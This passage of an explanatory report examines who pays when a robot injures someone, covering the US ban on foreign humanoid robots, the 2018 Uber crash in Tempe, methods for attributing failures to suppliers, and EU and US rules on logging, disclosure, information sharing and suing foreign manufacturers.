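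Schneider makes a stronger version of the objection. Ukraine has strong reasons to stop using Chinese drone parts but hasn't managed to, even in wartime. The United States might therefore end up with few competitive robots of its own instead of a secure domestic industry. Adam Chan replies that investors have put more than $5 billion into American drones since the FCC restricted foreign ones, and that new parts factories will need two or three years. That investment is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that American factories can make actuators at Chinese prices.

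The Foundation for American Innovation proposes a compromise for the transition to domestic parts. The Department of War would publish clear criteria for approving robots that American companies assemble with parts from secure allied suppliers. To qualify, a company would need a credible plan to make that transition.

Many American laboratories use Unitree's humanoids, so supporters and critics also disagree about how the ban would affect research. The analysts in Ma's article warn that it could slow American robotics. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks this fear is unfounded, because companies and research institutions can still import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing and development. But the FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40, which would suit a single laboratory much better than a company testing a fleet.

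Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticized the ban, saying, "Protectionism does not make the U.S. more competitive" (Chan Ho-him, *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, Associated Press, 2026). China promised to take all necessary measures to protect its companies. China has a lot to lose, since its companies have an estimated 85% of the global humanoid market.

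Adam Chan denies that the rule targets any country and says Unitree is free to build a factory in the United States. He also thinks security and industrial policy are inseparable, because the country needs its own supply of robots to be secure. The Foundation for American Innovation openly welcomes the "protected commercial market" that the ban creates. China's charge therefore seems partly right. The risk of remote takeover is real, but it does not explain why the maker of a German robot needs a plan for an American factory.

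### What the ban does for an injured guest

The ban does not help the guest in Ohio. The hotel can keep using its robot because it was imported before the ban, and the guest still has the same claims against the same companies.

The origin test also doesn't make a new robot safe to stand next to, because it depends on where the robot was made and what its parts cost, not on whether its arm stops when a hand is in the way. An American robot can pass even if its model mistakes fingers for a suitcase handle, and a carefully tested German robot can fail.

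Future victims may still benefit indirectly, because more robots will have an American hardware maker that victims can sue at home. In the earlier Ohio example, an American maker with enough money or insurance would have paid the €80,000 that the guest could not collect from the Chinese one. But the American maker might be a start-up with less money than Unitree, and the guest could then still lose that sum.

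American robots will still contain Chinese parts. The FCC did not list actuators and other robot parts separately, so integrators can still import them. Through 2028, a robot with $30,000 of components could contain almost $10,500 of Chinese parts. If a defect in one of those parts injured someone, the American company that built it into the robot would probably have to pay the victim and then try to recover the money in China.

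Compulsory insurance for every robot maker, foreign or domestic, would help victims more directly than a ban. But it would not stop a hostile government from taking control of the robots, so people who mainly fear an attack would still want a ban.

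## Whether a harmful movement can be traced to one supplier

The guest in Munich can win against the integrator without knowing which part failed, but supporters of the other positions need to know more about the cause. To make the model maker pay, someone has to show that its model was defective, and to divide the €400,000 by fault, a court has to know roughly what each company did wrong. The cause matters even to people who want to keep rival countries' robots out, because a hostile command and an ordinary bug can make the arm swing the same way.

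### Four causes of the same broken arm

Suppose the robot saved its camera images, the model's commands, the controller's instructions to the motors and the measured position of each joint. By comparing these records, an investigator could often find the step at which the movement became dangerous.

| Possible cause | What an investigator would probably find | Who probably holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
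| The model mistook the guest's hand for part of the suitcase | The model commanded a path through the hand, and the arm followed it | Hotel or integrator (images and commands); model maker (the exact version of the model) |
| The controller let through an unsafe force | The motors received more current than the force limit allowed | Hardware maker, which may be the only company able to decode the log |
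| An actuator overshot | The joint travelled further than the controller's target | Hotel (the arm itself); hardware maker (factory test results) |
| The integrator set the force limit too high | Every part followed its instructions, and the force stayed within the limit | Integrator (settings and risk assessment) |

A drifted joint sensor would make this comparison unreliable. If the sensor measures 40 degrees when the joint is really at 45, the log shows a match with a target of 40 even though the joint is 5 degrees off. The investigator would have to measure the arm on a test bench or work out its true position from the camera images. A badly tuned controller can also make a working actuator overshoot, so the investigator would need to test the actuator with a controller that is known to work.

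To confirm that the model made the mistake, the investigator could feed the saved images back into the same version of it and see whether it commands the same movement. Many robot models start each movement from random numbers, so one test may not be enough. An expert can run an open model without its maker's help, but a closed one requires the maker's cooperation, and the maker may have replaced that version long before the trial.

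Many robots probably won't have such complete records. One uncompressed camera stream of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 images a second fills about 100 gigabytes an hour, so the robot may overwrite its images before anyone saves them. The clocks used for the logs must also agree. If two logs are a tenth of a second apart, a hand moving at two metres per second appears 20 centimetres from its true position.

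### The Uber crash in Tempe

Even with excellent records, investigators may find that several things went wrong together. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with its own computers, cameras and radars, and with a laser scanner supplied by Velodyne. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

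Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, only as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had not provided for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency, and then to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then braking could no longer prevent it, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles (63 kilometres) per hour.

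The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's design disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo had made this possible, and both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but the British test centre Thatcham Research reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy.

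The failure therefore came partly from combining the two companies' systems. The radar interference and the conflict over the brakes arose only when Uber put its system into Volvo's car, and Uber's first solution removed a protection that the ordinary car had. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority, so both systems could work at once. These changes required both companies to cooperate, which may be harder for a Chinese hardware maker and an American model maker.

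Investigators could reconstruct all this because Uber gave them its system's data and video. Volvo's modules had kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, which was useful for checking Uber's figures on the car's movement. The module that records the activity of Volvo's safety systems had nothing to record because those systems were off. Without Uber's data, the investigators would have found it very hard to explain why the car didn't brake.

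### Who was held liable for the crash

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of Uber's operator to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors, but it did not list Volvo.

These conclusions did not determine who had to pay, because the agency doesn't assign liability and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after the crash (Woodall, 2018, *Uber reaches settlement with family of autonomous vehicle victim*). Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement spared Uber a possible precedent on liability. No court appears to have ruled on whether Volvo or any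 other supplier shared responsibility.

An Arizona county attorney wrote to a fellow prosecutor that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable (Polk, 2019). The only person convicted was Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who was supposed to catch the system's mistakes. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

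### When every supplier says its part worked

Within days of the crash, the suppliers had started to defend themselves with claims that could all be true at once. Insurance Journal's *Supplier Claims Uber Disabled Its Safety Tech in Volvo* (2018) reports that Aptiv, which supplied the Volvo's standard radar and camera, said Uber had disabled its technology, so the technology had not failed. Velodyne blamed Uber's software. The Truth About Cars' *Don't Expect a Landmark Court Case From the Uber Self-driving Car Death* (2018) reports that Mobileye, a chip supplier to Aptiv, ran its own software on the crash video and found that the software recognized Herzberg before the impact.

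A similar story about a robot is much less certain. *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) describes a robot arm that misjudged the orientation of a component in a German car plant in 2024 and injured a worker. Six parties reportedly denied liability. The robot maker said that the arm had met its mechanical specifications, the AI vendor that its vision model had met the accuracy promised in the contract, and the integrator that it had followed the vendor's guide. The plant operator, the component's supplier and the insurer also gave reasons why they were not liable. The worker's claim took 14 months to resolve.

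Shaik presents this case as fact in the abstract but names no plant, company or court, and there seems to be no independent report of the accident. The abstract also leaves out Germany's workplace accident scheme, which would normally pay first. The case is therefore best treated as an illustration. It is believable, because a vision model can meet a promised accuracy of 99% and still cause an injury with one of its remaining mistakes.

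### Calculating each supplier's share

A formula in the supply contract could settle such disputes without a long argument. *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) proposes one that compares each part with its specification, the written description of how it should behave. In a simulation, the method replaces a faulty part with one that meets its specification and checks whether the accident still happens. If no single replacement prevents the accident, it tries combinations. It then divides liability according to how far each correction moves the system away from failure.

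In one example, a car's speedometer, radar and brake computer are all faulty. The braking force reaches 420 units, and a force of 250 or more counts as a failure. Correcting either the speedometer or the radar reduces the force to 220, but correcting only the brake computer leaves it at 410. The formula therefore divides the liability equally between the suppliers of the speedometer and the radar. The supplier of the brake computer owes nothing, although its part was also faulty.

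Aryan and colleagues tested the formula on thousands of random simulated systems with 5 to 14 parts. They compared it with Shapley values, a slower method from game theory for dividing a joint gain or loss. When the formula considered combinations of up to three parts, its results differed substantially from the Shapley values in at most about 7% of cases. The formula is therefore a good substitute for Shapley values, but the test does not show that either method would divide the blame for a real accident fairly.

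A foundation model is a poor fit for this method, because nobody can write down the correct movement for every scene in a hotel lobby. If the contract promises only an average success rate, a supplier whose model meets that rate owes nothing, even if the model reached for the guest's hand. The method also requires somebody to test every part by feeding it inputs and observing its outputs, which a foreign supplier could refuse to allow. The paper leaves flaws in the manufacturer's overall design to future work, so the formula doesn't yet cover hazards like those of the Uber car, where two systems could not safely run together.

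### What researchers can detect and attribute

Recent research on robot foundation models mostly concerns detecting failures. *I-FailSense* (2025) checks whether a robot has carried out the wrong task, such as picking up a different object from the one specified, and was right 74% of the time in real-world tests. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two warning signs to raise the alarm early with little extra computing. One works well when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements, and the other when it keeps repeating an action that doesn't work. Such an alarm could stop the arm and save the camera images before the robot overwrites them, but it would not identify the supplier at fault.

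*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to finding a cause. It estimates how much the risk of failure would fall without each disturbance to the robot's view, such as fog, blur or poor lighting. The method uses the camera image and the instruction to produce two sets of numbers, one for the scene and one for the disturbances. It then sets the numbers for one disturbance to zero, leaves the rest unchanged and predicts the risk again. The robot therefore doesn't have to repeat its attempt with and without the disturbance.

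The method was tested on two robot foundation models, OpenVLA and π0.5, using 2,500 simulated object-handling attempts for each. When several disturbances occurred together, its estimates were off by an average of about 10 percentage points for OpenVLA and 6 for π0.5. General-purpose AI models given the same task were off by at least 24 and 25 points, respectively. The method was also used on a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl. In one attempt, the method gave little weight to a distracting object and recommended correcting the fog and darkness, and the robot succeeded once the lighting improved.

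This could help an investigator decide whether a dirty lens contributed to the hotel accident. But when nothing disturbed the view, the method predicted OpenVLA's failures poorly, scoring between 0.49 and 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.92 when the view was disturbed. The method would probably be of little use if the model mistook a hand for a handle in a bright lobby, through a clean lens.

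Companies can still dispute who is at fault after the cause of a failure has been correctly identified. Sobolewski and colleagues cite earlier tests in which changing the camera's viewpoint cut OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 1.1%. If the integrator mounted the camera in an unusual position, the model maker could blame the position, and the integrator could say that a safe model should cope with it. To decide between them, a court would need to know both what caused the failure and what the model maker had told the integrator about camera positions.

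### Logging duties in the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, as adopted in 2023, requires two kinds of records. Control systems must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software installed after the machine went on sale, and keep those logs for five years. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must also be able to record how their safety software makes decisions, and keep that data for one year.

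These duties would help most if the integrator or hardware maker had changed the safety software shortly before the accident, and less if the model had made a mistake. A model that only plans movements probably isn't safety software, so the rules may not require the robot to save the model's images and commands. It is also debatable whether a model that stays the same after training counts as self-evolving.

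The logs are meant for national authorities checking whether a machine meets the safety requirements, and the Regulation gives the guest no right to see them. A court might still order a company to hand over an existing log, although the company could argue that the law restricts the log's use to those checks. These duties do not apply to robots that go on sale before 20 January 2027.

### Disclosure orders and presumptions

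The European Union's Product Liability Directive can partly make up for missing proof. A guest who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is important for technical records such as motor current data.

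The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage

The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, say that a product without the logging the law requires also breaks a safety requirement (European Union). A manufacturer therefore gains little by leaving it out.

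If the guest establishes a defect and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the court must presume a defect or a link to the injury that the guest has shown to be likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

These rules should make the claim against the integrator fairly easy. An arm that swings into a guest collecting a suitcase looks like an obvious malfunction, though the integrator might reply that the arm moved normally and the guest reached into its path. If the presumption holds, the guest doesn't have to identify the faulty part.

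The claim against the model maker is harder. Suppose the four causes in the table are equally probable and only one of them occurred. Each then has a probability of 25%, so the guest can't show that a defect in the model is likely, if "likely" means more probable than not. Even if the robot was almost certainly defective, the guest may be unable to show that any particular supplier's part was. The guest would depend on disclosure, or on the model maker's refusal to disclose.

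In Ohio, the guest would have no such list of statutory presumptions. But American pre-trial discovery lets each side demand documents from the other, often far more than a German court would order. Many American courts also let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, much as the AI LEAD Act would. With four suspects, that inference would again be stronger against the maker of the whole robot than against one supplier.

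### Records in another country

A disclosure order covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the guest sues only the integrator, and only the Chinese hardware maker has the key to the controller's log, the integrator cannot hand over a readable copy, and the court should not presume a defect from its failure to do so. This hardly matters to the guest if the robot's malfunction was obvious.

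If the guest sues the hardware maker directly, the presumption is more useful. A German court cannot send officers to Hangzhou to copy a server, but it can, without China's help, presume that the arm was defective if the company withholds the log. The company would then have good reason to produce the log, which it may need to rebut the presumption. It is less clear what the court should do when the company's home country forbids sending the data.

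A presumption can also lead a court to blame the wrong company. An American model maker might refuse to disclose its training data for fear of losing trade secrets, and the court might then presume that the model was defective even though a joint sensor had drifted. The guest could collect from another company, but nobody would have found out that the sensor needs replacing in every other robot of that type.

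The integrator has more to lose from missing records than the guest does. After paying the €400,000, it must show which supplier was at fault to recover anything. Under German law, a company that pays a joint debt takes over the victim's claim to the extent that the others owe it a share. The integrator could therefore argue that it takes over the presumptions too, but no court has yet had to decide this under the new rules.

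The integrator could avoid much of this difficulty before selling the robot. It could refuse to buy a body whose logs it can't read, and set the robot to copy the last minute of images, commands and joint data to a server in Germany whenever the arm meets unexpected resistance. To test a closed model, investigators would still need the exact version that ran on the day of the accident, so the licence would have to require the model maker to keep all versions and let an independent expert run them.

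## Whether EU law makes suppliers pass on safety information

If the integrator in Munich had known that the model sometimes treats a hand as part of a suitcase, it might have prevented the accident by keeping guests away from the counter or buying a different model. The model maker may have seen the problem in its own tests, but such results can put off customers, reveal trade secrets and become evidence in court, so it has reasons to keep them private. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires AI suppliers to share this kind of information, but in July 2026, before that requirement had taken effect, the EU removed most robots from its scope.

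### What Article 25 requires

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" of an AI system, the company that develops the system (or has it developed) and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Article 25 deals with high-risk systems that pass through several companies' hands. Under the current text, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider if it does any of these things:

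- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk
- changes the purpose of some other AI system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the first provider did not plan for it in the original safety assessment and it either changes the system's purpose or affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the first provider can therefore choose to plan for many later changes in its assessment, so that its customers can make them without becoming providers themselves.

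Once another company has taken over as provider, the first provider must still help it. Under the July amendments, this means handing over enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, for example for testing. The first provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Trade secrets remain protected.

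Under a separate rule, a company that supplies only a part, such as a model, must sign a written agreement with the provider that sets out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish their parts under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and fit into many systems. An open-source program that detects people, for example, would normally be exempt. The rule has no opt-out for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether they would still have to sign.

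The manufacturer of a product also counts as the provider of the AI inside it if the AI is a high-risk safety component and the manufacturer either sells it with the product under its own name or puts it into service under that name later.

The July amendments also let national authorities fine companies that break the duties to help or to sign an agreement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. None of this applies yet. Article 25 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

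### How machinery left most of the AI Act

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections, A and B. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the products' own laws. Almost none of these rules apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU writes matching requirements into those products' own laws instead. Machinery, which includes most robots, was in Section A until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved it to Section B on 27 July 2026.

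The same Regulation rewrote Article 2(2), which determines what still applies to high-risk AI in Section B products. Only three things do:

- Article 6(1), which defines when AI in a product is high-risk
- Article 60a, a new rule on testing in real-world conditions
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and deal with transition periods and reviews

Three further articles, on supervised test programmes, apply only once the product's own law contains matching requirements. Article 25 does not apply at all.

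The European Commission, the EU's executive, must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting serious incidents). Article 25 is missing from this list too, and the Regulation does not explain why.

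The Commission probably couldn't restore Article 25 on its own initiative. Its new power covers only the annex that sets health and safety requirements for machines, and a model maker's duty to sign an agreement would be hard to count as one. But the Commission might be able to require manufacturers to have certain documentation before building a model into a robot. That would help small integrators, because a model maker that refused to provide the documentation would lose every European customer, not just one that buys 20 licences a year.

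### Which robots Article 25 still covers

Section A still includes medical devices, toys, lifts and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other products. Article 25 will therefore cover many surgical robots, and perhaps some robot toys. But the Commission can limit Article 25 for these products where the product's own law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

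The hotel robot's Wi-Fi shouldn't bring it back under Article 25. The Wi-Fi also makes the robot radio equipment, which is still in Section A, but under the amended Act, AI does not become high-risk just because the product needs an outside check for radio interference.

A robot can also come under the Act because of its use. If the hotel's robot had software to recognize guests' emotions, for example, Article 25 would probably cover that software, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. Article 25 still wouldn't cover the model that plans the arm's movements.

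The Munich robot might have been outside Article 25 even without the July change. AI in a product is high-risk only if the law on that product requires an assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires one for certain machine-learning systems that perform a safety function, but a model that only plans movements probably doesn't perform one. Schnurr notes that the Regulation defines a safety component as something the machine could work without, or that an ordinary part could replace, and a robot can hardly work without its foundation model. The AI Act's definition is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers people, but a model that meets it still isn't high-risk if the robot needs no outside assessment.

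The change therefore matters most to an integrator that buys AI for a safety function from another company. If the Munich robot used another company's person detector that had learned from examples, the integrator could, before the change, have demanded a written agreement covering what it needed to know about the detector. Now it has to negotiate for that information.

### The case for the change and the unions' criticism

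The European Union justifies the change by the overlap between the two laws and the need to simplify the rules for machines with AI. The concern is reasonable, because a company under both laws would have to work with two meanings of "safety component", and an integrator with 30 employees has nobody to spare for a second set of paperwork. The new machinery requirements must also give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They are officially due no later than the Act's own rules would have been, because the EU postponed those rules for AI in products to the same date.

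Trade unions have criticised the change. Workers spend the most time next to machines, and they have lost requirements that were already law in exchange for ones the Commission still has to write. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's rules will not apply in the meantime. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents member states' governments, can block the Commission's text within two months, or four if either asks for more time.

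A delay may be short or may not happen. The loss of Article 25 is more serious because the law sets no date for replacing it.

### What the integrator needs to know

The new machinery rules could give integrators duties they cannot fulfil properly without their suppliers' help. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists information that suppliers could share to help a provider meet some of the AI Act's main requirements. The table applies part of this list to the Munich robot, assuming that the machinery rules will resemble the Act's and cover this robot.

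| Integrator's duty | What the model maker could share | Example for the hotel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Risks it has found and tests it has run | How often the arm reached for a hand in trials |
| Check the training data | Types of data and known gaps | Whether the training videos show people reaching for luggage |
| Ensure accuracy | Conditions in which performance drops | More mistakes when guests wear gloves |
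| Monitor the robot after sale | Updates and newly discovered problems | A new version that moves the arm faster |
| Report and investigate serious incidents | Incidents in other robots with the same model | A similar injury at a hotel in Lyon |

The integrator could discover some of this by testing the robot, although that may take tens of thousands of trials. It could not learn what happened in Lyon from testing.

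Information about updates matters because a change to one system can make another unsafe. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital program that estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second program raises alarms on the ward based on that estimate. An update that improves the estimates may make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm program.

The same could happen between a robot's model and its controller. Suppose the controller takes 0.2 seconds to react to an obstacle, and a model update doubles the arm's speed from 0.5 to 1 metre per second. The arm now travels 20 centimetres before it starts to brake, instead of 10. If the integrator set a safety distance of 15 centimetres for the old version, the robot can now hit someone before the controller reacts.

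### Duties of general-purpose model makers

Another chapter of the AI Act applies to companies that make general-purpose AI models. The machinery change does not affect it, because these duties attach to the model and not to the product that contains it. If the Munich robot's model is general-purpose, the model's maker must provide documentation to companies that want to build it into their own AI systems. According to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), the integrator should use these documents for its own risk assessment and then write documentation for the whole system.

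The documentation must give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. It covers the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, how it works with other hardware and software, and the kinds of data used to train it. This is useful but less than Article 25 would require, because model makers have no express duty to disclose known failure modes or give access for testing. A model maker might try to comply by saying only that performance may vary near people, when the integrator needs to know, for example, that the robot arm reached for a hand in three of 10,000 trials.

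A model maker outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The American model maker would need one unless its model is free and open-source.

Free and open-source models are also exempt from the documentation duty, except for the most powerful ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Teichmann reports that it is still unclear how open a model must be to be exempt. An integrator that downloads an open robot model may therefore have no right to documentation beyond what the model's maker chose to publish.

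The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Makers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An integrator that receives no documentation can complain to the AI Office. Complaining costs much less than suing a large foreign company, but the integrator cannot make the AI Office act.

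### Whether a robot model is general-purpose

These duties help the integrator only if a robot foundation model counts as general-purpose, which is uncertain. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Under the rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the model's training must have used more than 10²³ calculations, and the model must be able to generate language, or to make images or video from text.

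A model that outputs only joint positions fails the second part, however large it is. But some robot models write the next step in words, such as "pick up the suitcase", before they plan the movement, and these could pass if their training was large enough. Two models could therefore direct a robot to make the same dangerous reach, but only the maker of the one that also writes text would clearly owe the integrator any documentation.

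The test is only an indication, so a model that fails it can still be general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. If a company advertises one model for carrying luggage, folding laundry and clearing tables, the Commission has a good argument that the model is that versatile. The company could reply that these are all versions of one task, moving objects by hand. The guidelines give this reply some support, because they treat even a very large model as too narrow if all it does is transcribe speech. On balance, a model that outputs only movements probably falls outside the rules for now, but the Commission could help integrators a great deal by saying clearly whether it does.

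### When further training creates a new model maker

Many companies train an existing model further, which can make them providers of a new general-purpose model. Schnurr summarises the Commission's general test as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes a provider if its further training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

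The Munich integrator is very unlikely to reach that level. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²³ calculations to train, so the threshold is 2 × 10²³. If the integrator trains the model on luggage videos for a week, using eight chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, it uses about 2 × 10²¹ calculations, or about 1% of the amount that would make it a provider.

The threshold creates a bigger problem further up the chain. A robot company may start with another firm's general-purpose model, which processes images and text, and train it to control an arm using far less than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Judged by the threshold alone, the robot company is not a provider and owes the integrator no documentation. The other firm must document the original model, but it has never seen that model control an arm.

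The general test suggests the opposite, since learning to move a heavy arm near people is a large change in what a model can do. The Commission would have good reason to give that change more weight than the amount of computing used. Even then, the robot company would have duties only if its version of the model was still general-purpose. Teichmann notes that such a company should mainly have to document its own changes, which are what the integrator needs to know about.

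### How information sharing works in practice

There is little direct evidence of how well suppliers share safety information under the AI Act, partly because Article 25 has not taken effect. Schnurr's two papers and Teichmann's article analyse the law rather than what companies do. Schnurr wrote his papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, in a project with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Some of these companies would have to share information as suppliers, so his proposals to limit their duties deserve some caution.

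Schnurr reports that companies building AI systems are already asking their suppliers what help they can expect with the high-risk rules. But a company may not know who all its suppliers are. The Munich integrator has a contract with the model maker, and may have none with the firm whose model the model maker built on. That firm may not know that its model is being used to move luggage in Germany.

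Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts. The integrator would ask the model maker, and the model maker would ask its own supplier. This is more realistic than expecting a small integrator to find and sign an agreement with every company involved. But the chain fails if one company does not pass on the question or the answer, and Article 25 sets almost no duties between suppliers.

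He also wants suppliers to be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms. The exclusion would not apply if the supplier had a contract for the high-risk system and had accepted that use, for example by marketing its product for it. That condition is essential for robots, because without it a company that sells a model for moving objects near people could escape its duties by adding a sentence to the licence.

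Trade secrets are another obstacle, and Schnurr's proposals seem more clearly useful here. A supplier could publish general information, share test results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. For example, an independent laboratory could examine the model maker's 10,000 trials and tell the integrator the highest arm speed at which no dangerous reach occurred. The model maker would not have to reveal its training data.

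Cooperation is most likely to fail after an accident, when each company fears being sued. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident, but Schnurr finds no duty for suppliers to help beyond the one in Article 25, which no longer covers machinery. The provider also has to keep only the logs it controls. If the robot sends its images to a model on the supplier's servers, some of the most useful records may be on those servers.

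The integrator also needs to pass information back to the model maker, which can spot a pattern only if its customers report what they see. But according to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. American car suppliers, by contrast, must report safety defects to the regulator. Schnurr suggests an industry database of AI incidents, like those in aviation, which could collect some of the same information about robots if companies were willing to report to it.

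Teichmann proposes standard contract clauses that would oblige model makers to warn customers about newly discovered risks and help correct them. He is more optimistic than Schnurr about the Act as a whole, and argues that its division of duties means no company can "evade responsibility by pointing fingers". He wrote in June 2026 and still treated the changes to the Act as a proposal. For robots, his conclusion now looks too hopeful, because a supplier can blame the integrator without having signed any agreement to help it.

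### The Commission's unfinished guidelines

The Commission must publish guidelines on how Article 25 works. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as planned, and according to Schnurr they were still forthcoming in June 2026. The amended Act sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how its requirements fit with the product laws in Section A, but none for those on Article 25. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only the preliminary question of which systems are high-risk.

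The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms for providers and their suppliers. Because machinery is now outside Article 25, neither the guidelines nor the model terms would bind the companies behind the hotel robot. The integrator could still copy the terms into its next offer to the model maker and add a clause requiring notice of every known failure near people, but the model maker could refuse.

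## Whether a foreign supplier can be sued and made to pay

The guest in Ohio may need to collect money from the Chinese hardware maker. If a sensor in one of the robot's joints drifted and the American integrator is bankrupt, there may be no other liable company. In the earlier example, the guest lost €80,000 even though the integrator was solvent, because no other company owed the hardware maker's share. To collect from the hardware maker, the guest needs an American court with power over it, valid delivery of the lawsuit, evidence, a judgment, and assets to collect from, and the claim can fail at any of these steps.

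### Whether an Ohio court has power over the hardware maker

Under the US Constitution, an Ohio court can generally hear the guest's claim only if the hardware maker deliberately did business in Ohio and the claim is connected with that business. Three Supreme Court cases deal with products that reached a state through other companies.

*Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987) began with a motorcycle crash in California. The rider blamed a burst tyre and sued the Taiwanese maker of its inner tube, which tried to recover its costs from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. The rider then settled, leaving only the dispute between the two Asian companies. The Supreme Court held that it would be unreasonable to make Asahi defend that dispute in California. But the justices split on whether a component maker can be sued in a state just because it knows its parts regularly end up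 there. Four thought this was enough, and four wanted something more, such as advertising in the state or designing the part for its market.

In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's metal-cutting machine severed four of a worker's fingers in New Jersey. The company had sold its machines through an independent American distributor, and no more than four had reached New Jersey. The Court ruled that the worker could not sue the company there, even though the company had wanted customers anywhere in the United States. Again, a majority of the justices did not agree on a single explanation.

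*Ford v. Montana* (2021) was more favourable to victims. Ford argued that it could not be sued in the states where two accidents had happened, because it had made and first sold the cars elsewhere. The Court rejected this argument 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Ford had a sufficient connection to those states because it advertised, sold and serviced the same models there.

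If the Chinese hardware maker advertises its humanoids in Ohio and regularly sells them there, the guest can rely on *Ford* even if the integrator bought this robot's body in another state. But Tsolakidis (2022), in *Handle with Care*, reads the ruling as requiring extensive contacts that "systematically serve a market" in the state. Shipping three robots to Ohio universities from a web shop may not be enough. A Shenzhen company that makes only the joint sensor and sells it only to the hardware maker is even harder to sue in Ohio, because it resembles Asahi and may not know that its sensors end up there.

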